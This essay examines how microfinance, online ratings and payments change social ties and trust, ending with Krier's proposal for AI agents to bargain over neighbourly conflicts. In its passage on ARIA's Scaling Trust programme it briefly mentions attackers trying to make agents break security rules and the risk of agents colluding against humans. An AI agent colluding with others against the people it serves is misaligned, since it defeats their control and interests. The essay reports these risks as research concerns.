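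They give reasons to doubt some of the alternative explanations. If microfinance had made whole villages richer, people might have needed their friends less, but other studies find little effect on average incomes or spending. If borrowers had replaced old friends with the women in their repayment groups, ties between borrowers and non-borrowers should have suffered most, but they did not. It is harder to rule out that relations soured more generally, for instance because of quarrels over who got loans, since this might also have affected people who had not borrowed.

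### How strong the evidence is

BSS chose which 43 villages to enter as it expanded outwards from Bangalore, and these were larger than the villages it did not enter. Comparing changes over time accounts for any lasting difference between the two groups, but it assumes that their ties would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Large villages near a booming city might have been growing less close-knit anyway. The results held when the researchers allowed villages of different sizes to follow different trends, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

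Random selection solves that problem in Hyderabad, but the data on ties are poorer. The researchers measured ties only once, after the lending had ended, and did not map who knew whom. In each neighbourhood, they asked roughly 55 households how many ties they had and how many neighbours they knew with particular traits, such as a government job or five or more children. From these answers they estimated how likely different kinds of household were to know each other.

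The estimates suggest that ties between likely borrowers became rarer in the early neighbourhoods, but when asked directly, likely borrowers there reported about 0.5 more non-financial ties on average than those in the late neighbourhoods. The estimates and the direct answers agree better for unlikely borrowers, whose ties fell on both measures.

Neither overall decline is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The Hyderabad decline was significant in Banerjee and colleagues' 2021 working paper, where p was 0.048, but the change to 0.062 in the published version should hardly affect how convincing it is. The two studies are also more convincing together than either is alone. Combining their p-values with Fisher's method gives about 0.03, and the researchers formed their hypotheses from the Karnataka data before they looked at networks in Hyderabad, so they could not choose hypotheses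 to fit the Hyderabad results.

The evidence that unlikely borrowers lost ties to one another is stronger, with p-values of 0.002 in Karnataka and 0.004 in Hyderabad (0.035 without adjusting for household and neighbourhood characteristics). It is much less certain that they lost more ties than likely borrowers did. In Karnataka, the p-value for that comparison was 0.086, or 0.292 after adjustment.

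The Hyderabad survey also suggests that the damage lasts. Nobody had been able to borrow from Spandana for about two years, yet the neighbourhoods with more past lending still had fewer ties. The tea-shop model alone doesn't explain this, because in the model people's reasons for going out return once the loans stop, and their ties return too. Real friendships may take longer to rebuild, or people may have got used to staying in, as parents in Haifa kept coming late after the fine had ended.

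### Markets and reciprocal exchange

Kranton's *Reciprocal Exchange* (1996) had already given a theoretical reason to expect markets to displace favours. In reciprocal exchange, people give goods or help now and expect something in return later. They don't have to search for a trading partner, as they would in a market, but they have less variety because they can get only what their partner can provide.

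In Kranton's model, people keep their side of a reciprocal arrangement because cheating would end it. That penalty is mild if they can easily buy what they need on the market, which is easier when many other people use it. Each person who moves to the market therefore makes reciprocity harder for everyone else to sustain. Conversely, each person who relies on favours leaves the market with fewer buyers and sellers, which makes reciprocity easier to sustain.

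The whole population ends up using either the market or reciprocity, depending on how many people used the market at the start, and it may end up with the worse system. Reciprocity can be more efficient if people's needs are fairly simple and one partner can meet many of them, but a large enough market will still destroy it. If people want specialized goods, a market is better, but widespread reliance on favours can stop it from developing.

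Kranton gives an example of each system driving out the other. The !Kung people of the Kalahari shared meat, exchanged gifts and built their huts facing inwards so that everyone could see what others had. After the government of Botswana encouraged trade with them, they began to hoard goods, turned their huts away from one another and moved their hearths indoors. In Cairo, people used personal connections to get jobs and subsidized soap because these were hard to get otherwise. This was partly because so many people used connections.

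These examples fit the theory but don't test it, since the !Kung encountered new goods and a new way of life along with the market. The people in Kranton's model are also entirely self-interested. The market makes them less sure that a partner will return a favour, but they have no goodwill for it to crowd out. Nor does the theory easily explain the Indian results, because the lender offered little alternative to two households that were unlikely to borrow from it.

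Coffee mills in Rwanda provide a better test of whether outside options weaken informal agreements. Courts there do little to enforce contracts between mills and farmers, so they rely on informal agreements. A mill may lend farmers money before the harvest, farmers may sell it coffee on credit, and the mill may help them in other ways afterwards. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020), in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, combined these practices into an index and examined how it changed when a mill had more competitors nearby.

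Mills might open where relations with farmers are already unusually good or bad, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used an engineering model to score each square kilometre of the country on its suitability for a mill. They compared mills whose own areas were equally suitable but whose surroundings, 5 to 10 kilometres away, differed in suitability for competitors. One more mill within 10 kilometres lowered the index by 0.28 standard deviations.

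One reason is that a farmer who has taken a loan from one mill can more easily sell to another. Competition also cut the mills' profits, which gave them less to lose by breaking their promises. The extra mill reduced farmers' revenue by about 8 per cent. They sold less coffee to the mills and processed more at home, and home-processed coffee sells for a lower price. The mills in the study already had six competitors on average, so the result does not imply that farmers would be better off with a single buyer.

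Money can disturb village ties even without a new market. *Development Projects and Economic Networks* (Heß, Jaimovich and Schündeln, 2021) studies a World Bank programme in The Gambia that gave randomly selected villages money for projects they chose themselves. Each village received about $10,000, a large amount for 30 to 40 households in a country where average income was $700 a year (Sauter, 2022, *Money can't always build a better community*). The researchers found significantly fewer transfers between households in the villages that got the money.

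*The Evolution of Networks During the Development Process*, an earlier paper on the programme, interpreted this as a shift from a gift economy to a more formal one, as in Kranton's theory. But the money also strengthened village elites. A tractor, for example, mostly helps people who own land. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the Gambian losses to political manoeuvring of this kind and to the difficulty of deciding together how to spend so much money, neither of which played a part in microfinance.

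### Friendship or insurance

Formal finance can also bring people together. In *The Economic Returns to Social Interaction*, Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2013) randomly assigned 100 groups of first-time microfinance borrowers in Kolkata to meet weekly or monthly. More than a year after the experiment ended, women from the weekly groups saw each other outside meetings 37 per cent more often than women from the monthly groups, although most pairs no longer belonged to the same loan group. The weekly borrowers were also about a third as likely to default on their next loan. The difference in defaults remained when the monthly groups were compared with groups that met weekly but repaid monthly, so it came from the meetings and not from frequent repayment.

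These results are compatible with those from Karnataka and Hyderabad, because Feigenberg and colleagues compared borrowers with other borrowers, not with neighbours outside the groups. Both studies suggest that friendship depends on regular meetings. A lender that brings its clients together every week may build ties among them while leaving fewer people at the tea shop. That would fit the smaller loss of ties between likely borrowers in Karnataka. Other financial tools may do less harm. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in Nepal in which people who received savings accounts kept more of their old ties and formed new ones with people without accounts.

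The Kolkata study also tested why the women helped each other. Each woman had a 1 in 11 chance of winning a shop voucher, and could give extra lottery tickets to members of her first loan group. Giving tickets reduced her own chance of winning but raised the group's overall chance. For some women, chosen at random, the prize was easy to divide. This should matter to women who hoped for a share of the winnings, but not to those who gave only out of kindness. Women from the weekly groups were 32 per cent more likely than women from the monthly groups to give a ticket when the prize was divisible, but only 16 per cent more likely when it was not. The meetings had therefore built a kind of insurance, though perhaps not only that.

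Informal loans fell and spending varied more, which suggests that the lost ties had also served as insurance. The loss of advice ties shows that these relationships provided more than insurance. It doesn't show that people valued them for their own sake, because advice is useful too and the same neighbour often provided both advice and loans.

People may let a friendship lapse when it stops being profitable even if they cared a lot about it. In the tea-shop model, two unlikely borrowers would still enjoy each other's company, but they no longer run into each other. Their lost friendship may have had considerable intrinsic value, which a count of lost ties would not measure. As with unpaid blood, a better test is how much they would give up to have the old tea shop back if they could get loans and insurance elsewhere.

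In the Gambian villages, people had fewer everyday dealings with one another after the money came. But those who suffered an illness, a death in the family or a poor harvest still received more help than others, as they did in villages that had received no money. This is a hint that mutual insurance can survive a decline in everyday dealings.

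## Ratings on Couchsurfing and eBay

Households in Karnataka borrowed rice and money from people they had known for years. Couchsurfing, a website launched in 2004, let travellers stay for free in strangers' homes. It replaced long acquaintance with profiles, a search page and public reviews from earlier hosts and guests. Research on such reviews seems to conflict. As ratings accumulated on Couchsurfing, the friendships members made there became weaker, but in experiments modelled on online markets such as eBay, ratings made people more willing to trust strangers.

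### What profiles, search and ratings do

Two strangers who might deal with each other have to find each other, and each has to judge whether the other will behave well. Slee (2013), in *Some Obvious Things About Internet Reputation Systems*, calls these the problems of coordination and trust. Search solves the coordination problem, but it doesn't make any particular stranger safer. It may make the average stranger more dangerous, because dishonest people can also find partners more easily.

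A profile gives the stranger a name, a face and a few interests. *The Cost of Anonymity in the Sharing Economy* reports that customers distrust and avoid sellers who have no photo. But a thief can upload a friendly photo too. Slee explains that a sign of good character is informative only if it is easy for trustworthy people to show and hard for others to imitate. A profile may therefore reduce people's fear of a stranger more than it reduces the danger.

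Ratings are harder to fake because other people write them, and they give people a reason to behave well. Suppose a seller can gain $40 by sending a buyer a broken camera, and a bad review would cost her $5 of profit on each of her next 20 sales, or $100 in all. If half of cheated buyers leave a review, she expects to lose $50 by cheating, which is more than she gains. If only a third do, she expects to lose about $33, so cheating is profitable. A buyer who relies on this calculation has assurance, but less than a good contract would give, because a bad review doesn't return the buyer's money and hurts the seller only if later buyers read it and stay away.

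Many ratings carry little information. Slee collected 190,129 ratings from BlaBlaCar, a French site that matches drivers with passengers. Of these, 187,971 gave five stars, 2,152 gave one star, and six fell in between. Slee attributes this to fear of retaliation, since drivers and passengers could see each other's reviews and respond in kind. *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hiding reviews until both sides had finished reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. It also cites a 2026 finding that personal contact between hosts and guests raises ratings. Ratings may be least reliable for stays in which people got to know each other.

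A finer scale can make ratings more informative. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) compares three versions of a ride platform's rating system by how well a driver's current rating predicted the tone of her next ten reviews. The gap in tone between drivers with the top and bottom ratings was 0.09 when passengers had only two options and 0.26 under the latest version.

The platform decides how accurate its ratings are, with its own profits in mind. In the model in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025), a platform can profit from somewhat inaccurate ratings, but only up to a point. To charge a higher commission, it has to make the ratings more accurate, because otherwise good sellers could not afford to stay. Buyers then benefit from the more accurate ratings, which sellers pay for through the commission.

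Platforms also differ in how much risk they leave to their users. *How Platform Exchange and Safeguards Matter* (2024) reports interviews with people who had used both Couchsurfing and Airbnb, where guests pay. Couchsurfing had no formal safeguards, and a guest who upset her host might have nowhere to sleep that night. Guests therefore cared more about the host than the place when choosing where to stay. One guest said that a friendly host far from the centre was better than an untrustworthy host with a good address.

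### Weaker friendships on Couchsurfing

Couchsurfing members rated each friendship on a seven-point scale that went up to "best friend", and separately rated how much they trusted the person, up to trusting them with their life. Other members could see the friendship rating but not the trust rating, and could read the references that hosts and guests left for each other after a stay.

According to Stanford News' *Trust erodes over time in the online world, Stanford experts say*, the Stanford sociologists Paolo Parigi and Karen Cook concluded that the accumulation of ratings made relationships easier to start but weakened them "after a certain threshold." The research covered about two million ties that members formed between 2003 and 2011, and included interviews and observation. Friendships tended to be stronger in the early years, when the rating system was still developing and members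 knew little about the people they were about to meet.

The interviews suggest a reason. An early host recalled that his guest would talk while he listened, and that he had never before spoken to a stranger until late at night. Later members welcomed the ratings, partly because they felt safer, but had become "more calculating about the types of strangers they hoped to meet." A host who has read sixty references, or has had an AI agent read them, has less left to discover about her guest over dinner. Her invitation may also mean less to the guest, because hosting someone with sixty good references takes less trust than hosting someone nobody has vouched for.

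This explanation is plausible, but several other things changed in the same years. Couchsurfing grew from about 6,000 members at the end of 2004 to a million by mid-2009. Slee describes the early members as adventurous young travellers who heard about the site from one another and cared about it as a community. People who joined later may have been more interested in free lodging than in friendship, in which case they would have formed weaker ties even without ratings. An experienced host who has had fifty guests is also unlikely to become close to all of them.

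Some of the early friendships were also older than the site. Stanford's *Update on Current Research Findings on CouchSurfing*, a summary of preliminary results, reports that in the first few years local networks in America consisted mainly of friends who had joined together. Couchsurfing asked members whether each tie had begun before they joined, so researchers can separate these friendships from new ones. It is harder to account for differences in who joined.

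Time complicates the comparison too. *Rating Friends Without Making Enemies* (Adamic, Lauterbach and colleagues, 2011) analysed three million of the site's ratings and found a correlation of 0.59 between how long two people had known each other (on a logarithmic scale) and how close they said they were. A friendship from 2004 had seven years to deepen by 2011, which would matter if members updated their ratings. Members also disagreed about what the ratings meant. They labelled 45 per cent of all connections "CouchSurfing friend". Some took this label to mean that the two were not close, while others used it for anyone they had met through the site.

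An experiment could separate the effect of ratings from the effect of growth. A platform could check every guest for safety, let the host accept or decline, and then show the full references to only some hosts, chosen at random. If ratings weaken friendships by leaving less to discover, hosts who had not read the references should be closer to their guests a year later. Without such an experiment, ratings remain a credible but unproven cause of the Couchsurfing result. *Bewelcome.org* (2014) points out that researchers who used the site's data from before it became a company are no longer allowed to share them, so outsiders cannot easily recheck the result.

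Weaker friendships could still matter. Parigi, State and colleagues (2013), in *A Community of Strangers*, followed a random sample of 10,000 American members from 2003 to 2010 and counted how often they logged in. Members who made new friends through the site became more active afterwards. Having old friends on the site did little to keep members involved and may even have made them less active.

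### From a free website to a company

Couchsurfing began as a nonprofit run largely by volunteers, who lived together in rented houses around the world. In 2011, after it had tried for years to get tax-exempt status and failed, its founders told the staff at a meeting that it would become a for-profit company. Input's *Paradise lost* reports that investors put in $7.6 million, and that one employee remembers "shock and awe and tears" at the meeting.

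Some members were furious. In *couchers one year anniversary* (2021), volunteers who built a rival site complained that a corporation had "co-opted" couch surfing as a movement. But these members may not have been typical. Jun-E Tan, who studied Couchsurfing for a doctoral thesis, found that most users did not object to changes as long as the site stayed free.

The growth that followed probably affected the practice more than the change in legal status did. Under a new chief executive in 2012 and 2013, advertising and easier registration brought in many users. Relatively few of them wanted to host, while many wanted a place to stay, so travellers took longer to find a bed. Reports of sexual assault by hosts also became more frequent, though the chief executive of the time attributes this to a greater effort to confront the problem. Hosting strangers depends on enough people being willing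 to give before they receive, and a company that needs to grow has reason to admit people who are unwilling to do so.

In May 2020, during the pandemic, Couchsurfing began charging most members $2.39 a month or $14.29 a year. A week later it apologised for giving no warning. This fee differed from the Haifa fine and from payment for blood because it went to the company, and hosts still received nothing. The company had also tried letting members charge for hosting, but this and its other attempts to raise money had little success.

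By then, paid hosting was widely available elsewhere. The Community Data Science Collective's *What we lose when we move from social to market exchange* describes exploratory models in which each extra $100,000 in a city's median house price was associated with about 43 more Airbnb hosts and about 4 fewer Couchsurfing hosts per 100,000 residents. People may be less willing to host for free when they could rent out a spare room for a good price. Expensive cities may also have fewer spare rooms, which would reduce free hosting even if people were just as generous, but would not explain the extra Airbnb hosts.

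Free hosting survived on a smaller scale. By about 2021, BeWelcome, a French nonprofit run by volunteers, had more than 160,000 members, and its offshoot Trustroots had more than 60,000. Two travellers in Australia started Couchers.org within days of Couchsurfing introducing its fee, and *50k couchers milestone reached* (2025) reports that it had reached 50,000 users five years later. The site needs little money to run. *couchers inc financials 2025* (2026) lists costs of about $3,000 for the year, two thirds of it for servers.

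The volunteers' unpaid work is evidence that some people value free hosting for more than a cheap bed. One person interviewed for the comparison with Airbnb also knew travellers who could easily afford to pay but used Couchsurfing "because they want that human experience." These people still want formal tools to protect them from strangers, even on a non-profit platform. Couchers.org has added identity and phone checks, and in 2025 it was working on address checks and better tools for reporting members.

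### Kuwabara's experiments on ratings and trust

In 2011, Couchsurfing's investors included the firm of Pierre Omidyar, who had founded eBay on the idea that people are basically good. Kuwabara asked whether using a rating system like eBay's makes people more inclined to believe this or leaves them dependent on the ratings. In three studies, Kuwabara looked at how people treated strangers once the ratings were gone.

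In the first study, 101 students acted as clients in an online market. In each round, a client had 10 points to spend on hiring an agent at one point an hour. Good service returned 3 points an hour to the client. Bad service returned half a point and paid the agent twice as much as good service did. Some students had no protection. Others had a contract that fined a bad agent with 90 per cent probability, dealt with the same agent every time, or saw agents' ratings and added their own. After eight rounds, all the students moved to a market with new agents and no protection.

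A companion experiment put 83 other students in the agent's position and measured how much good service they gave. The next table compares each group, after its protection ended, with students who never had protection.

| Protection in the earlier rounds | Clients' trust afterwards | Agents' trustworthiness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Binding contract | Lower | Possibly lower (p = 0.078) |
| Same partner every time | No clear difference | No clear difference |
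| Ratings | Higher, by about 1.6 hours out of 10 | Higher |

Contracts worked best while protection lasted, and clients who had them hired agents for nearly the full ten hours. After it ended, those clients trusted strangers least. The result for agents who had been rated is less secure than the table suggests, because agents without protection became less trustworthy over the rounds. The rated agents were not clearly more trustworthy than the unprotected agents had been at the start. Kuwabara cautiously suggests that ratings may only keep trustworthiness from falling.

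People who feel very safe may react more strongly when protection ends, whatever kind of protection it was. Kuwabara therefore weakened the contract in the second study to a 50 per cent chance of a fine, which lowered cooperation to the same level as under ratings. Once protection ended, students who had used ratings were still more trusting and more trustworthy than those who had used contracts. The clients also answered questions on a seven-point scale about whether most people are honest and kind, averaging 5.0 in the ratings group and 4.1 in the contract group.

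The third study recruited eBay users on Mechanical Turk. They played a game in which one person could send money to a stranger, the experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. Half reported their eBay ratings before the game and half afterwards. Among those who reported their ratings first, people with more positive ratings sent and returned more money. Buyer ratings were associated with sending more, and seller ratings with returning more.

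Among those who played first, a good record on eBay made no detectable difference. A rough comparison of the published estimates suggests that the difference between the two orders is unlikely to be due to chance for returning money (p of about 0.01) but could be for sending it (p of about 0.09). eBay may therefore give people a reason to think of themselves as trusting without changing their everyday behavior.

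### Why some risk might help

Kuwabara's explanation is that trust grows when people take moderate risks that turn out well. Without protection, dealing with a stranger is so risky that people hardly try. Unprotected clients in the first study risked only 3 or 4 of their 10 points. A strong contract makes dealing so safe that people learn nothing about each other's goodwill. Ratings reduce the risk enough for people to go ahead, but a well-rated agent can still cheat, so hiring one still takes some trust.

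Kuwabara thinks that people mainly learn about themselves, rather than about whether strangers are honest. On this view, a client who hires a stranger for seven hours on the strength of a few ratings comes to see herself as a trusting person, while a client with a contract can attribute her confidence to the contract. Learning that strangers are honest would not explain the results of the first study, where the agents were computer programs that gave good service every time, whatever the protection. Clients with no protection had the best evidence of honesty, because nothing was forcing the agents to behave. Yet they ended up less trusting than clients who had used ratings. A habit of hiring for long hours would not explain the results either, since the contract group had hired for the longest and fell the furthest. However, none of the studies measured how people saw themselves.

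The idea that moderate risk helps is consistent with Bohnet and colleagues' finding that medium enforcement did the most harm, because the courts in their game compensated cheated players. A bad review doesn't repay a cheated buyer, so buyers still have to choose carefully.

The largest doubt concerns the perfect agents. In an earlier experiment by Bohnet and Huck, real people took both roles, and after the ratings ended, trust and trustworthiness fell back to the level of people who had never had ratings. Even with ratings, cooperation had rarely exceeded 50 per cent, perhaps because players saw only what a partner had done in the previous round. Ratings may build trust only where nearly everyone already behaves well, as on much of eBay, which would limit what they could do for a market full of cheats.

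### Trust in strangers and the depth of friendships

Kuwabara measured generalized trust, while the Couchsurfing research measured how close particular people became, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Ratings could easily raise one and lower the other. For example, a member who has had twenty good stays with well-reviewed hosts may trust people in general more without having become close to most of those hosts.

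In Adamic and colleagues' Couchsurfing data, close friends almost always trusted each other highly, but members also gave high trust ratings to people they barely counted as friends. Trust depended slightly more on who the person was, while friendship depended slightly more on the particular pair. This suggests why ratings help with trust but not with friendship, since a host can tell other hosts that a guest is honest but cannot pass on her friendship with him.

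Long relationships have the opposite limitation. In Kuwabara's experiment, people who dealt with one partner throughout came to rely on that partner but were no more trusting of anyone else. If people in a town replaced old friends with well-rated strangers, they might report more generalized trust in a survey but also be lonelier.

Both effects may also come from the same reduction in risk. The first few references make a frightening guest only moderately risky, and Kuwabara expects trust to grow at that moderate level of risk. The next fifty may remove most of the remaining uncertainty, and with it the chance to show goodwill. That would fit the threshold that Parigi and Cook describe. Kuwabara also warns that a rating system could become coercive enough to erode trust. Nobody has yet followed the same people to see whether their trust in strangers rises while their new friendships become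 shallower.

Ratings can also widen the range of people someone is willing to trust. People tend to trust others who resemble them, but a 2017 study of Airbnb by Abrahao, Parigi, Cook and a data scientist at the company found that a good reputation could overcome this tendency, at least under controlled conditions. Abrahao told Stanford News (2017) that such tools could make markets fairer, especially for users from underrepresented minorities. Old friendships often do little to widen trust in this way, because people tend to make friends with others like themselves.

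The benefit depends on fair ratings. *Tackling Peer-to-Peer Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* objects that prejudiced people will also give hosts prejudiced ratings, which steer later customers away from those hosts. Ratings had not removed prejudice from Airbnb. *Offline Biases in Online Platforms* (2018) examined which guests had stayed with which hosts in five cities, and for some cities and property types it found signs that people chose others like themselves or avoided particular groups.

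People still rely on personal experience when ratings are available. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) reports a market experiment in which an attack on sellers' ratings did surprisingly little damage. Buyers could recognise sellers by their nicknames and preferred those they had dealt with before, even after the researchers controlled for each seller's public reputation. The Stanford team likewise found that direct experience of a person affected trust on Couchsurfing more than references did. After people use ratings to choose a partner, they can build a relationship only if the platform lets them find that partner again instead of assigning a new stranger each time.

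## The proposal to let AI agents bargain over everyday conflicts

People can choose whom to host or buy from, but they rarely choose their neighbours, and they have to live with their neighbours' music, cars and building work whether or not they trust them. Mostly they put up with it, ask for a change, or complain to someone who can forbid it. In his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposed that people's AI agents should bargain over such things instead. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity.

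### Coase and the noisy party

The idea comes from Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which applied his thinking about transaction costs to activities that harm others. If the two sides could bargain without cost, they would find any deal that left both better off, whichever side the law favoured.

Suppose a loud party is worth $60 to a host and a quiet night is worth $40 to the neighbour. If the host has a right to make noise, the neighbour will offer at most $40 for quiet, so the party goes ahead. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the host can pay her $50, which leaves each of them $10 better off, and the party still goes ahead. If quiet were worth $80 to the neighbour, there would be no party under either rule. In both cases, the law affects who pays but not whether the party happens.

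Now suppose working out terms costs each of them $15 in time and embarrassment. A deal would gain them $20 in total but cost $30 to negotiate, so neither bothers. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the host cancels a party that was worth more to her than the quiet was to the neighbour. With thirty neighbours to consult, bargaining is hopeless, and the town sets a curfew. Hovenkamp (2014) had already asked how the legal system should handle conflicts in "very small environments", such as a nuisance dispute between neighbours. Krier proposes having AI agents do the bargaining, which would cut the $30 to a few cents.

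Krier acknowledges that who starts with which rights would matter even if bargaining were free. A neighbour who has a right to quiet might refuse to sell it for $80, but if she had to buy that quiet, she may not have $80 to spend. People also tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it.

### How the agents would bargain

In Krier's proposal, each person has an agent that learns her preferences in detail. It might learn that she tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or that she would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to her journey. The agent exchanges offers with other people's agents in a fraction of a second and makes deals in the background.

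His main example is a delivery truck. A family has a child with asthma, so their agent broadcasts a high price for diesel vehicles entering the street. The truck's agent compares the residents' total price with the cost of another route. Suppose nineteen households ask 2 cents each and the child's family asks $1.50, for a total of $1.88. The truck takes a detour if it would cost $1.20, but pays the residents and drives through if the detour would cost $3. When a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero, or even below it, "because they actually value her getting through fast."

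Krier would treat other conflicts similarly. When he lived in London, his neighbourhood closed its roads to most cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. With agents, a taxi could pay to cut through. In the 2026 podcast interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Benzell and Fradkin asked him who should hold the right to make noise. He suggested keeping the usual 11 p.m. curfew and having the right change hands then. Before eleven, a neighbour who wants quiet would pay the host, and after eleven, the host would pay the neighbour.

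A person whose consent is essential can demand an absurd price. For a building that needs every homeowner's agreement, Krier suggests that owners privately state the least they would accept, and that software use these figures to make one offer that pays every owner the same amount. He says that owners would then gain nothing by inflating their figures, but the owner with the highest figure could gain. If three owners would accept $10,000, $10,000 and $40,000, the payment must be at least $40,000 each, and the third owner can raise it by claiming to need $50,000. Krier also proposes a periodic tax on whatever price people claim, which would make exaggeration expensive.

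Krier also describes a mode of negotiation without money, in which each person has an equal vote regardless of wealth. He calls it essential for community values such as a neighbourhood's character, but he doesn't apply the distinction consistently. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, which is surely a question of neighbourhood character, Krier has the residents name a price. Somebody has to decide which conflicts go to a vote, and that decision can change who wins, since a majority may still be outbid.

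Krier's proposal still gives the law and the state important roles. Courts would make the trucking company pay if it broke a promise its agent had made. The state would define property rights and crimes, and no agent could help its principal break the law. The state would also prevent catastrophes that nobody can sensibly price, such as a man-made pandemic. Existing law would supply the starting rights, and people would change them through democratic politics.

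### What bargaining could improve

The proposal would help most where many people each lose a little. Suppose a factory's extra emissions would do $300 of harm to each of 10,000 residents. The total is $3 million, but hardly anyone will spend weeks organising a campaign over $300. Krier's agents could add up the residents' claims immediately and present the factory with a single demand. Similarly, a billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone losing access.

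Agents could also replace blanket rules with tailored ones. An airline can't easily tell a life-threatening nut allergy from a mild one, and it fears getting too many frivolous requests, so it refuses every request for accommodation. If agents could convey how serious each passenger's need was, the airline could grant the serious ones. Neighbors' agents could likewise arrange quiet during a baby's nap without an all-day ban on drilling.

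People without connections might gain too. Planning disputes often go to whoever has influence with the authorities, and connections also matter in small disputes. A woman who has lived on the same street for twenty years can ring the host and ask him to keep the noise down, while a new tenant who speaks little of the language may lie awake. An agent could ask for her in the host's language and spare her the embarrassment. It would give her something that other people get through acquaintance, as a blood bank does for a newcomer who would otherwise have to find donors among friends.

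Unequal wealth could undo some of this. Krier notes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash, and a coalition of poor residents might do the same, so the factory would still end up beside them. He proposes that the state or charities subsidise agents for people who cannot afford them. But in one version he would reserve generous subsidies for matters such as healthcare and democratic decisions, and exclude disputes over garage parking. Poor households would then get the least help with the everyday conflicts the proposal was meant to settle.

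### Markets full of agents

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to change bargaining because software does not get tired or impatient. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and start them long in advance. In their example, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. They expect agents to spread first where people already pay intermediaries, as in property and recruitment, and where preferences are simple. Someone selling a house cares mostly about price and speed, so a seller can instruct an agent more easily than a buyer can.

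Krier expects agents to start with everyday conflicts over the office thermostat, shared facilities in a block of flats and household chores. Few people hire intermediaries for these, and the preferences involved are not simple. For example, somebody who wants help with the washing-up may mainly want her partner to notice that it needs doing.

Shahidi and colleagues warn that people may not benefit collectively from AI agents, even if each person gains by using one. When AI makes it almost effortless to write a tailored job application, employers receive far more of them and find it harder to choose. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* simulates similar congestion, with customers' agents messaging contractors' agents to find a good match. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 to 2 per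 cent, and net welfare fell by 88 per cent. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss.

The simulation's exact numbers depend on how its designers set it up, but the remedy matters for favours. A parent's agent could ask every household within a mile to mind a child on Thursday, with no effort from the parent. Because asking would be so easy, the neighbours' agents would soon have to ignore such requests or charge for reading them.

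Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, doubts that agents will transform contracting quickly. He asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that no human could understand, and whether anyone who did should be liable for it. Even that contract would have gaps, and the informal understandings that fill them last only while each side expects the other to keep them. Bryan cites Macaulay's study of businessmen and asks what would keep AI agents cooperating.

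A British research agency is trying to build some of the missing machinery. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis published in February, describes tools for agents to negotiate, make and verify agreements without a platform in the middle. The programme leaves others to make agents capable and faithful to their principals, and concentrates on how agents can deal with one another safely when their aims conflict. It has three parts:

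- an "Arena" in which teams' agents compete at completing tasks without breaching their security rules, while attackers try to make them fail
- open-source tools for negotiating and for designing secure agreements
- basic research, for example on what anyone can prove about an agent's security

According to ARIA's web page *Scaling Trust*, the programme has nearly £50 million in backing, and agents in the Arena will run organisations that sell real products in a small economy. One intended application is an agreement under which a lender provably deletes a borrower's financial history after making its decision. Another is Krier's example of a truck that pays residents a fee to enter their street.

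Despite the programme's name, most of this is assurance. Marro, an agency-funded researcher, describes his subject in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* as negotiation and contract enforcement between agents "that don't trust each other". The thesis raises serious safety questions about surveillance, leaked data, unequal access and agents colluding against humans. It doesn't address whether people who rely on these tools would trust one another less.

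### Bans, courtesies and favours

Whether Krier's proposal threatens anything people value depends on what it would replace, and his examples differ a lot in this respect.

| Example | What a deal between agents would mainly replace |
|---|---|
| Delivery truck on a residential street | A ban, or no limit at all |
| Taxis on roads closed to through traffic | A ban |
| New building | A planning decision |
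| Nuts on a plane | The airline's rule, or a request to the next passenger |
| Late party | A curfew, and a good deal of courtesy |
| Parking between neighbours | A rule in some streets, a favour in others |
| Chores and the office thermostat | Give and take |
| Neighbour in labour | Other drivers making way |

The trucking company and the residents have no relationship for bargaining to spoil. If the driver currently ignores the child's asthma, a fee can hardly displace his consideration for her, and the family gains. The same is broadly true of taxis, factories and developers. Bargaining might improve on a ban in these cases, because the person harmed gets the money.

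Noisy parties are a harder case. The curfew is the written rule, but hosts also warn the neighbours, invite them, and turn the music down when someone knocks. A host whose agent has paid for the noise may feel entitled to make it, as the parents in Haifa perhaps felt entitled to be late once they paid for it. Two features of the proposal make this more likely. The payments would often be tiny, and participants offered tiny payments did worst in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment with test questions. The payments would also go to the person disturbed, and in Kornhauser and colleagues' laboratory test, fines backfired with considerate people when they were paid to the injured partner.

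An authority imposes a fine, whereas Krier's neighbour has agreed to the noise, at least through her agent. Asking her permission and accepting her terms may be more respectful than assuming that she won't mind. Nobody has tested whether paying her crowds out consideration for others, as a fine can.

Krier's curfew rule also means that a mother who wants quiet for her baby before eleven would have to pay the drummer next door. Today she can ask, and he can stop for free out of kindness. Under Krier's system he could still turn down the money and stop anyway. But once his agent has quoted her $4, his silence is something she could have bought. Peter Singer thought a market in blood changed the gift of blood in the same way.

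### Whether an agent's concession is considerate

When the woman in labour finds the road clear, somebody seems to have been kind to her. Suppose three drivers each lose four minutes because their agents let her pass. The first driver had told her agent to give way to anyone in an emergency. The second driver's agent had inferred from her messages that she would want this. The third driver's agent came with the setting switched on, and she has never looked at it.

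The first driver was considerate in much the way that someone who signs a donor card is generous. She decided in advance, knowing she might lose something by it. The second driver's case is less clear. If she would endorse the choice when she heard about it, the agent acted on goodwill that she really had but didn't exercise. In the third case, whoever designed the agent was the considerate one. The outcome is just as good for the woman in labour, but she learns nothing about the driver from it.

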